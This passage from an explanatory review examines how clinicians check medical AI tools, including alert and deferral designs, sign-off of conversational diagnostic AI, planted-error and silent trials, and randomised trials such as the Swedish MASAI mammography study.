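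Such an audit is impossible if clinicians always see the AI's answer first. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians could see the AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits. That could mean the AI was usually right, that clinicians followed it, or both.

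Patients may also prefer the clinician to go first. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports an experiment with written scenarios in which participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making her own assessment.

### A check that runs in the background

An AI used as a background check alerts clinicians only when it strongly disagrees with their first judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied such a check at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

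Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077. After a further discussion among radiologists, 541 of these women returned for more tests, and 204 of them (38%) had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, but it takes two or three years of follow-up to find out. The alert can warn a radiologist who has missed a cancer, but not one who is about to recall a healthy woman. Radiologists may also start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, as clinicians seem to have done with hidden predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

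After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, with a similar recall rate. More than half of the difference came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. The study was not randomised, and some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans that the software had already labelled normal, which the researchers had to correct for in their analysis. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenyan primary care, has gone through a randomised trial.

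### Sorting cases so that clinicians see only some

The German software also labelled 59% of the AI group's examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these scans, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans labelled normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. However, those 20 cancers, about one per 7,700 unread scans, would have been missed. The Swedish MASAI trial sorted mammograms more cautiously, using AI to assign each scan to one or two radiologists.

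Passing some cases to a person is called deferral. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective analysis by Leibig and colleagues, simulated a system that made the final decision on scans it was confident were normal and referred the rest to a radiologist. The radiologist did not see how the AI had classified a referred scan, so its answer could not anchor her judgment.

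*Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces the idea behind deferral to C. K. Chow's "reject option", which weighs the consequences of an error against those of not answering. Some newer methods train the AI and the deferral rule together, using data on how well the human expert performs. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) describes a simpler approach that estimates the AI's uncertainty separately and passes every case above a threshold to the expert.

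#### The deferral rule

The AI should decide a case when its expected cost of error is lower than the expected cost of human review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, includes the reviewer's own mistakes in the second figure:

- cost if the AI decides = chance that the AI is wrong × harm of that error
- cost of review = cost of the clinician's time + chance that she is wrong × harm of her error

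Suppose thyroid software estimates the chance, *p*, that a nodule is malignant. As in the earlier example, a missed cancer counts as ten needless biopsies. The time a review takes counts as a tenth of a needless biopsy, and the clinician misjudges 10% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones.

If the software calls the nodule benign, the expected cost is 10p. If it recommends a biopsy, the expected cost is 1 − p. It gives whichever answer costs less. Review costs 0.1 + 0.1 × [10p + (1 − p)]. For four nodules, the rule works out like this:

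| Estimated chance of cancer | Software's answer | Cost if the software decides | Cost of review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Benign | 0.10 | 0.21 | Software |
| 5% | Benign | 0.50 | 0.25 | Clinician |
| 30% | Biopsy | 0.70 | 0.47 | Clinician |
| 60% | Biopsy | 0.40 | 0.74 | Software |

The clinician reviews nodules with an estimated risk between about 2% and 42%. The software handles a 60% nodule alone and sends it for biopsy, because an unnecessary biopsy does little harm and the clinician would wrongly dismiss one in ten cancers.

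If the clinician had time to review only one nodule, she should choose the 5% one. Reviewing it saves slightly more than reviewing the 30% nodule, even though the software is much less certain about the 30% nodule.

#### What happens when the AI's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the software's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the nodules to which it assigns a 1% risk are malignant. If the true figure is 5%, the software classifies 1,000 such nodules as benign and misses 50 cancers instead of the expected 10. The loss is equivalent to 500 needless biopsies instead of 100. If clinicians had reviewed all 1,000 nodules, the loss would have been equivalent to 245. Because no clinician sees any of these nodules, nobody can notice the problem.

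Good calibration on average isn't enough either. If 900 of the 1,000 nodules have a true risk of 0.5% and the other 100 have a risk of 5.5%, the overall risk is exactly 1%. Checking only the average would miss those 100 patients, whom a clinician should have seen. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which this kind of uneven calibration made deferral harmful for under-represented conditions.

Language models' stated confidence can be badly calibrated. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of models reading brain scans, in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%. If a rule sent clinicians only the answers with stated confidence below 80%, many of those errors would go unreviewed.

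Estimates of the clinician's error rate can be wrong too. The cases that the AI defers to her are often harder than average, so she may be less accurate on them than on all cases combined. A hospital should measure her error rate on deferred cases when she knows that the AI has declined to answer, since knowing this may change her decisions.

### Sign-off after the AI has finished a consultation

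Under sign-off, the AI talks to the patient and a clinician later approves the result, unlike in pilots where an AI prescribes without prior review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that may not give a patient an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It works as follows:

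1. g-AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history by text chat, then asks further questions to choose between possible diagnoses.
2. A separate program checks each reply before the patient sees it, and rewrites any that contain individual advice.
3. g-AMIE asks the patient to confirm a summary and ends the chat. It then writes a medical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient.
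4. A physician reads the note and transcript, edits what she wants, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both human groups followed the same ban on individual advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of notes. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

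| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Questions about warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct leading diagnosis (graded by an AI) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Messages authorised, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
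| Favourable rating of overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE gave the reviewing physicians better material than either human group did, but their edits did not reliably improve it. According to the independent raters, edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The difference fits the error-rate formula, since a reviewer has less to correct when the first answer is better.

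The edits may have been more useful than these ratings suggest. Reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. Some reviewers also edited with billing or the patient's understanding in mind, so they may have disagreed with the raters about what a note is for. Still, the raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of g-AMIE's cases.

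Sign-off is particularly weak when the AI fails to ask something, because the reviewer can't find the missing answer in the transcript. g-AMIE left out about a third of the questions about warning signs, though a good clinician wouldn't ask all of them either. Reviewers said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient. Errors in the summary are easier to fix, but only if the reviewer checks it against the transcript. In one note, g-AMIE left out pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

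Review took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation. That figure compares this study with an earlier one, so differences in the cases or physicians could explain part of the time saved. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier. They found the review work demanding.

The human groups had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, so their scores are weak evidence of how they perform in normal practice. The actors also worked from prepared scenarios with known answers. Real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly, have several problems at once or want to discuss something other than the reason they booked.

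### Studies with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Unlike with g-AMIE, the AI could tell patients about possible diagnoses and a physician watched every chat live. The patient then saw a primary care clinician, who was supposed to have read the transcript.

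The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. They stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. Raters found its treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

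The clinic's later check did not always happen. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians said they'd had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Research staff had to email the transcripts, and Brodeur and colleagues expect that connecting the AI to the clinic's records will help. The study had no comparison group and excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. There were no safety stops in 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

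Live supervision also takes a physician's time for the whole chat, so it can't save the time that sign-off might. In February 2026, Google announced a larger test. Schaekermann and Chen's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a randomised comparison with standard practice at Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the study as ongoing.

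Clinicians already routinely sign off notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medicines, and some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination that could not have taken place. In a planted-error study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. If clinicians caught the same share of errors in scribe notes, and each faulty note had one error, more than one note in five would still contain an error after sign-off.

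### The time cost of checking

A careful check can take as long as doing the work without AI. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. The page displayed each section beside the relevant charts to make checking quick. The physicians changed about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical errors. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant the same effort as writing the report by hand, which was not significantly different from no saving.

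Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. The physicians remained responsible for every report, so they rechecked all of it, no matter how accurate the draft was. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying who was responsible. The study also relied on the physicians' impressions instead of timing them, and one of the three physicians rated using the drafts as worse than writing by hand.

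How clinicians correct the AI's drafts also affects their effort and the accuracy of the result. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing its draft directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting physicians concentrate on the passages where the AI's confidence is lowest. This would save time for the same reason that deferral does, and would fail in the same way if the AI's confidence were high where it was wrong. A physician who signs a report after only skimming a high-confidence passage about a patient's allergies is relying on the AI's calibration.

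## Testing clinicians and AI together before use

A hospital that plans to rely on a clinician's review can test that review before any patient depends on it. The hospital needs several kinds of test because each one leaves out something that matters in a clinic.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | How often the AI is wrong on data somebody has already collected | How it performs on data from ordinary staff, and what clinicians do with its output |
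| Multi-reader study | How decisions change when many clinicians read many cases with and without AI | How the same clinicians behave with a full workload and real patients |
| Usability test | Whether clinicians understand the display and can carry out a correction | How often they notice that a correction is necessary |
| Planted-error test | The error detection rate | How often the AI makes such errors in practice |
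| Silent trial | The AI's errors, failures and delays on live data | How clinicians respond to its output |

### Choosing the comparison and the margin

The claims that an AI "preserves safety" and that it "improves safety" need different evidence, and neither shows whether the clinician's review adds anything.

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI preserves safety | Clinicians with AI against current care | Harm is not greater by more than a preset margin |
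| The AI improves safety | Clinicians with AI against current care | Harm is lower, by more than chance would explain |
| The clinician's review adds safety | Clinicians with AI against AI alone | Harm is lower with the review |

Current care should mean what the clinic does now. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, generally recommends comparing clinicians who use the software with clinicians who read without it. If the software is meant to act as a second reader, the guidance also allows a comparison with two clinicians. At a clinic where two radiologists already read every mammogram, comparing one radiologist using AI with one working alone would be too easy a test.

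Researchers show that an AI preserves safety by running a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose clinicians now find 90% of thyroid cancers and the margin is five percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −3 to +2 points, the AI passes, because even the worst plausible result is within the margin. If it runs from −8 to +4, the AI fails because the loss could exceed the margin, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A small study can easily find no significant difference even when the new arrangement is dangerous.

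The margin should be the largest extra harm that patients and clinicians would accept in return for the AI's other benefits, such as fewer biopsies. It also has to be much smaller than the benefit of current care over no care, or a nearly useless arrangement could pass. The margin is easier to judge as a number of patients. For a group of hospitals that sees 1,000 thyroid cancers a year, a margin of five percentage points means accepting up to 50 more missed cancers.

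A lenient margin can let a harmful AI pass. Suppose the margin is ten points and an AI lowers the cancer detection rate from 90% to 84%, with a confidence interval for the change of −9 to −3 points. The AI counts as non-inferior even though the trial has shown that it is worse. Losses can also add up over several updates. If each version's detection rate is three points lower than the last version's, each can pass a five-point margin, but three updates lower the rate from 90% to 81%. Comparing every version with the original standard of care prevents this.

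A margin on overall accuracy is especially risky when the disease is rare. In a clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant, software that labeled every nodule benign would be 95% accurate but miss every cancer. The thyroid software that Ding and colleagues studied would be about 85% accurate there but would find most of the cancers. Tests therefore need a separate margin for missed cancers.

A lenient margin also makes the trial much smaller, which gives researchers a practical reason to prefer it. If both arrangements really find 90% of cancers, a trial with separate groups of patients needs about 565 cancers per group to have an 80% chance of passing a five-point margin, but only about 141 for a ten-point margin. If 5% of nodules are cancerous, each group needs about 11,300 nodules to include 565 cancers.

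### Stored images and live scanning

Testing an AI on stored cases is quick and can cover thousands of patients, but somebody has already selected the data. Several earlier studies found that S-Detect, a thyroid program built into ultrasound machines, made junior physicians more accurate. In many of these studies, experienced operators performed the scans and picked the best image for the AI to analyse.

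*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, the live experiment described earlier, removed that help. Each of the 20 operators had ten minutes with each of the five patients to scan the nodule, grade it, choose an image for S-Detect and grade the nodule again. Their biopsy recommendations were no more accurate after they saw the AI result (69.2%) than before (69.8%).

A beginner who reads an expert's stored image benefits from the expert's scanning as well as from the AI. In a live clinic, the beginner supplies the image, so a badly chosen one can lead both the beginner and the AI to the wrong conclusion. S-Detect correctly classified two of the benign nodules in every scan, but the one cancer in only 15% of scans. That cancer had smooth margins and no calcification, so it may have been an unusually hard case.

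Edström and colleagues also point out that physicians in the earlier studies judged whether a nodule was benign or malignant, while physicians in their trial judged whether its grade and size called for a biopsy. An AI could improve the first judgment without changing the second.

The operators changed 11 recommendations after seeing the AI result, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. A recommendation counted as right if it matched the opinion of three experts, who thought four of the five nodules needed a biopsy, so a right recommendation did not necessarily mean finding a cancer. At least one change concerned each of the five patients, and four changes concerned the same benign nodule, so at most four can have concerned the cancer.

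The trial is good evidence that the operator affects the AI's accuracy. But its 100 scans covered only five nodules in five patients, so it is weak evidence of S-Detect's accuracy in general. It also doesn't show that S-Detect preserves safety, because the researchers set no margin for acceptable loss and the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one.

A live test can include more patients. In *Real-Time AI-Based ACR TI-RADS Classification of Thyroid Nodules*, Wehmann, Freesmeyer and colleagues (2026) ran another system during the scans of 118 consecutive patients with 276 nodules and compared its grades with an expert panel's. This design tests the AI under more realistic conditions, but it doesn't test whether a clinician would correct the AI's mistakes.

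### Many clinicians and many cases

A multi-reader study compares how clinicians read cases with and without AI. It needs many clinicians and many cases because clinicians vary in skill and cases in difficulty. In the most efficient design, every clinician reads every case both ways.

The main danger is that clinicians do better the second time because they have seen the case before. The FDA recommends randomising the order and leaving at least four weeks between readings of the same cases. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found gaps from one week to six months. Four studies had no gap and let readers revise their answers straight away, and another four did not report how they dealt with the problem.

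Researchers often include a higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, because readers would otherwise spend most of their time on healthy patients. The FDA accepts this but warns that it probably changes how readers perform. The agency also advises against choosing cases according to how the software performs on them, so a study of average performance should be separate from a test that deliberately includes software errors.

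Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision for each case. Comparing these with the correct diagnosis shows whether the clinician corrected the AI, followed it into an error or rejected good advice.

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, recorded all of this. Their AI analyses a hoarse patient's voice and suggests one of seven categories, including precancerous or malignant lesions, before a doctor examines the larynx. In the study, 32 clinicians each categorised 25 patients without AI. One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases again with their own answers and the AI's suggestions, and could change their minds. The published figures give these counts for the 800 assessments:

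| AI output | Clinician's first decision | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 281 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 94 | 146 |
| Wrong | Right | 74 | 28 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 157 |

The AI was wrong in 264 assessments and right in 536, so:

error detection rate = (74 + 5) ÷ 264 = 30%

harmful override rate = (15 + 146) ÷ 536 = 30%

The clinicians answered first, so in most of these harmful overrides they kept their own wrong answer after seeing the AI's correct one.

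The clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% after seeing the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right in 67% of the same assessments. The clinicians corrected 79 of the AI's errors and introduced 161 new ones. They had little ability to tell good advice from bad. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its category in 39% of cases where it was right and 30% of cases where it was wrong.

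The result is better for precancerous or malignant lesions, the most dangerous category. Clinicians identified 75.0% of them with the AI's help, up from 53.9% without it. The AI's suggested category was correct for 74.3% of them in the full test set. Clinicians using AI also raised slightly fewer false alarms for these lesions than the AI did, so a hospital that cares mainly about cancer might still want clinicians to review the AI's suggestions.

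Every clinician worked without AI first, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the case again. Hou and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because clinicians whose first answer was right changed it 5% of the time when the AI agreed, but switched to the AI's wrong category 24% of the time when it disagreed. They call for a comparison group that reviews the cases again without AI, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the second look.

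A study that records only changes in clinicians' answers can show whether AI helped them, but not how well they checked it. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports a test in which pathologists judged whether treatment before surgery had eliminated a breast cancer. Without AI, they were wrong in 11.1% of readings. With AI, they corrected errors in 8.5% of readings and made new ones in 2.2%. Most of the corrected errors were cancers they had wrongly judged to be gone, which makes the gain more valuable. Calculating the share of the AI's errors they caught would also require knowing when the AI was wrong.

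### Testing the interface

A clinician who notices an AI error must also be able to correct it. In a usability test, clinicians carry out realistic tasks on the finished interface while observers record mistakes and hesitations, then ask what caused them. For thyroid software, the tasks might include recognising that the results from two planes conflict, replacing the AI's grade and cancelling a biopsy request. Participants should be the kinds of staff who will use the software, and they should work with the interruptions and time limits of a normal clinic.

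According to the FDA, factors that may affect clinicians' performance include the timing of the software's output, the number, size and shape of the marks on an image, and the user's knowledge of what the software looks for. If a developer changes any of these after a multi-reader study, the results may no longer apply.

A usability test can also reveal misunderstandings. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, asking a few clinicians what a hidden prediction meant might have shown early that some took it as reassurance.

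These tests can be small if the aim is to find common problems. With 15 participants, a mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once. For a mistake that one user in 100 makes, the chance is only 14%, so a test that finds no mistakes does not rule out rare ones with serious consequences.

### Planting errors and counting how many clinicians catch

An accurate AI makes too few errors in an ordinary study to show reliably how often clinicians catch them, so researchers can deliberately add more. The best source is mistakes the software has made on stored cases. A test of thyroid cancer software should include both missed cancers and false alarms and report a detection rate for each, since clinicians may be much better at catching one than the other.

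*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a design that lets researchers compare how readers judge the same scan with and without wrong AI advice, which the first trial by Qazi and colleagues could not do. Nine readers examined two sets of brain scans in two sessions at least four weeks apart. In each session, they read one set with AI and the other without, and the sets were swapped for the second session. Across the two sets, the AI raised false alarms on ten scans. The readers did not know the purpose of the study or the mix of cases.

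The researchers also showed the readers five correct AI results beforehand to build trust. That may have made the readers less suspicious than a neutral introduction would have, but clinicians who have used a good AI for months may be just as trusting.

#### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose a hospital expects clinicians to catch 80% of planted errors and wants a 95% confidence interval of five percentage points either way. If every review is independent, the number of wrong outputs that clinicians must review is:

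n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

Reviews by the same clinician are not independent, because a careful clinician tends to catch more errors across all their reviews. The within-clinician correlation, ρ, measures how similar one clinician's results are, from 0 (no more similar than chance) to 1 (identical). If each clinician reviews *m* planted errors, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many reviews as it would if the reviews were independent. With ten reviews per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 467 reviews.

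| Planted errors per clinician | Reviews of planted errors needed | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 345 | 69 |
| 10 | 467 | 47 |
| 20 | 713 | 36 |

A test needs fewer clinicians if each one reviews more errors, but with this correlation, a test with fewer than 25 clinicians can't reach the target however many errors each one reviews. Under the same assumptions, nine readers reviewing ten false alarms each would give a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

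The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are varied enough to represent the software's errors in general. If all 47 clinicians review the same ten errors, the hospital learns much more about how well clinicians catch those ten than about how well they would catch others. It is better to draw each clinician's errors from a larger pool.

The test also needs correct outputs between the planted errors to measure the harmful override rate. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, the hospital needs about 753 independent reviews of correct outputs. Including correct outputs also keeps errors realistically rare. If one output in 20 is wrong, a clinician has to review 200 outputs to see ten errors. If half are wrong, 20 outputs are enough, but the clinician will probably become suspicious.

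Many studies in this field are small. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* excluded 222 studies because they had too few participants. The remaining 45 studies had a median of 86 participants.

If a hospital plants errors during ordinary work, someone has to remove each one before it can affect a patient. Using stored cases avoids that risk, but the workload is less realistic.

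### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live patient data while the clinicians giving care can't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one such test of an AI built to identify infants whose swollen kidneys were caused by a blockage. On the original data, the AI's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning that it scored a random infant with a blockage higher than a random infant without one 90% of the time. On live patients, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

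The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, the proportion of blockages in the left and right kidneys, and the format of the images. After they dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. No clinician had acted on the faulty scores.

A silent trial can also expose failures unrelated to accuracy. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running such trials in pathology departments. The software records whether the system found the eligible cases, whether the analysis finished and how long it took. An accurate result is useless if it arrives after the pathologist has signed the report, or if it depends on information that was in the research data but isn't yet available when the doctor has to decide.

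A silent trial can't measure how well clinicians check the AI's output, because they never see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that silent running in the British health service eliminated the risk of automation bias. This also made the bias impossible to measure. But clinicians in a silent trial make their decisions independently of the AI, so the hospital can find out how often both make the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes limit how many of the AI's errors a review can catch.

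To count shared errors, the hospital must know the correct diagnosis, which may take years for a nodule that nobody biopsied. The hospital should also decide in advance what to do if the silent AI appears to have found a cancer that a clinician missed.

Methods for silent trials still vary widely. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some of them used measures with little clinical value, and no formal guidelines existed. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

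Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* that a successful silent trial does not by itself justify using the AI on patients. They recommend deciding in advance what criteria must be met to move to the next stage, naming the people responsible, and preparing a way to return to the previous arrangement. That next stage is a prospective study in which clinicians see the AI's output and keep the authority to decide.

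### Reporting the first live tests

Reporting standards differ by stage of testing. Li and Wang recommend STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, TRIPOD+AI for prediction models and CLAIM 2024 for the development and testing of imaging AI. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Li and Wang recommend DECIDE-AI for early live evaluation, when clinicians first use the system with real patients. It emphasises how the system, the clinicians and the workflow affect each other.

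For a thyroid study, Li and Wang want researchers to specify which decision the AI is meant to support, the software version, the thresholds and the operators' training. The report should also explain what happened when a sample was inadequate or the AI gave no answer, and describe any harmful or unintended decisions. These details let another hospital judge whether the results apply to its staff and equipment. A completed checklist does not show that the AI is useful, because researchers can report a poorly designed study in full.

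## Randomised trials in routine care

Tests done before an AI is deployed can measure how often clinicians catch its errors, but not whether patients fare better once a clinic relies on it. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign its use in routine care and follow the patients. Three large trials with results published in 2026 did this in Swedish breast screening, Kenyan primary care and British general practice. A clinician kept the final decision in all three.

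### What researchers randomise

The effect of an AI depends on the rest of the care pathway, such as when an alert appears, whether the clinician has time to read it and whether the patient can get a follow-up test. Researchers therefore use randomised trials to compare the whole arrangement, including software, training and staff, with current care. The result reflects every change that came with the AI, so researchers usually can't tell which one made the difference.

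The Swedish researchers could randomise individual women, because radiologists read a mammogram after the examination is over. Clinicians who see patients in person can't easily switch between working with and without AI. If software reminds a clinician in the morning to check a feverish child for dehydration, she will probably remember to do so in the afternoon with the software switched off. The patients she sees without AI then benefit from it too, and the trial underestimates its effect. To limit this contamination, the Kenyan researchers assigned each clinician to work either with or without the AI throughout. The British researchers assigned whole general practices, because the health service standardises its clinical, financial and data processes at that level.

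Cluster randomisation, the random assignment of groups of patients, generally requires more patients than randomising them individually. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information, as with repeated reviews by one clinician in a planted-error test. The Kenyan researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and expected to need 1.5 times as many patients as a trial that randomised them individually. Their target of 9,000 patients would therefore provide about as much information as 6,000 individually randomised patients. Randomising 100 clinicians instead of 9,000 patients can also leave the trial arms less evenly matched by chance.

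Intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomised, whether or not anyone used the tool. Suppose an AI stethoscope is useless, and a practice has 1,000 patients. Its doctors use the device on 100 patients who are short of breath, 10 of whom have heart failure, but not on the other 900, nine of whom have it. Comparing examined with unexamined patients would make the device seem to increase the detection rate tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Comparing all 1,000 patients with 1,000 similar patients at a practice without the device would show no difference, because both practices have 19 cases.

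The drawback is that an intention-to-treat analysis will find little benefit from a good tool if clinicians rarely use it. That is the right answer for a health service deciding whether to buy the tool, but not for a patient who wants to know whether it works. This dilution also makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, since a dangerous tool does no harm if nobody uses it. Readers of such a trial need to know how much clinicians used the tool.

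### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. European guidelines recommend two readers for every scan, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI group's scans were handled:

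1. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8–10, they read the scan first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. For roughly the top 1% of scores, their instructions were to recall her unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

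In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. The same 16 radiologists covered both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for about 106,000 women. The detection rates below come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the last two rows come from Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women.

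| | AI group | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Scan readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading without raising more false alarms. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one extra per 2,800 women, in view of the time saved. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result was within the accepted margin but would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be chance.

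The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

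The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help, but others might never have harmed the woman. In the interim analysis, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which may never progress, compared with 38 in the control group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, describes the extra cancers as a genuine benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the next screening rounds will be a better test, because radiologists should find fewer cancers then if the AI found them earlier.

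#### What the radiologists added

The interim analysis shows where radiologists found cancers in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists did about two-thirds of their readings on scans that contained six of the 244 cancers. If software cleared these scans alone, it might miss more than six cancers. The radiologists knew that the scores were low, which may have made them less attentive, so they may have missed some cancers themselves. They also recalled some women with low scores because the women reported a lump or another symptom, information that software analysing only the image would not have.

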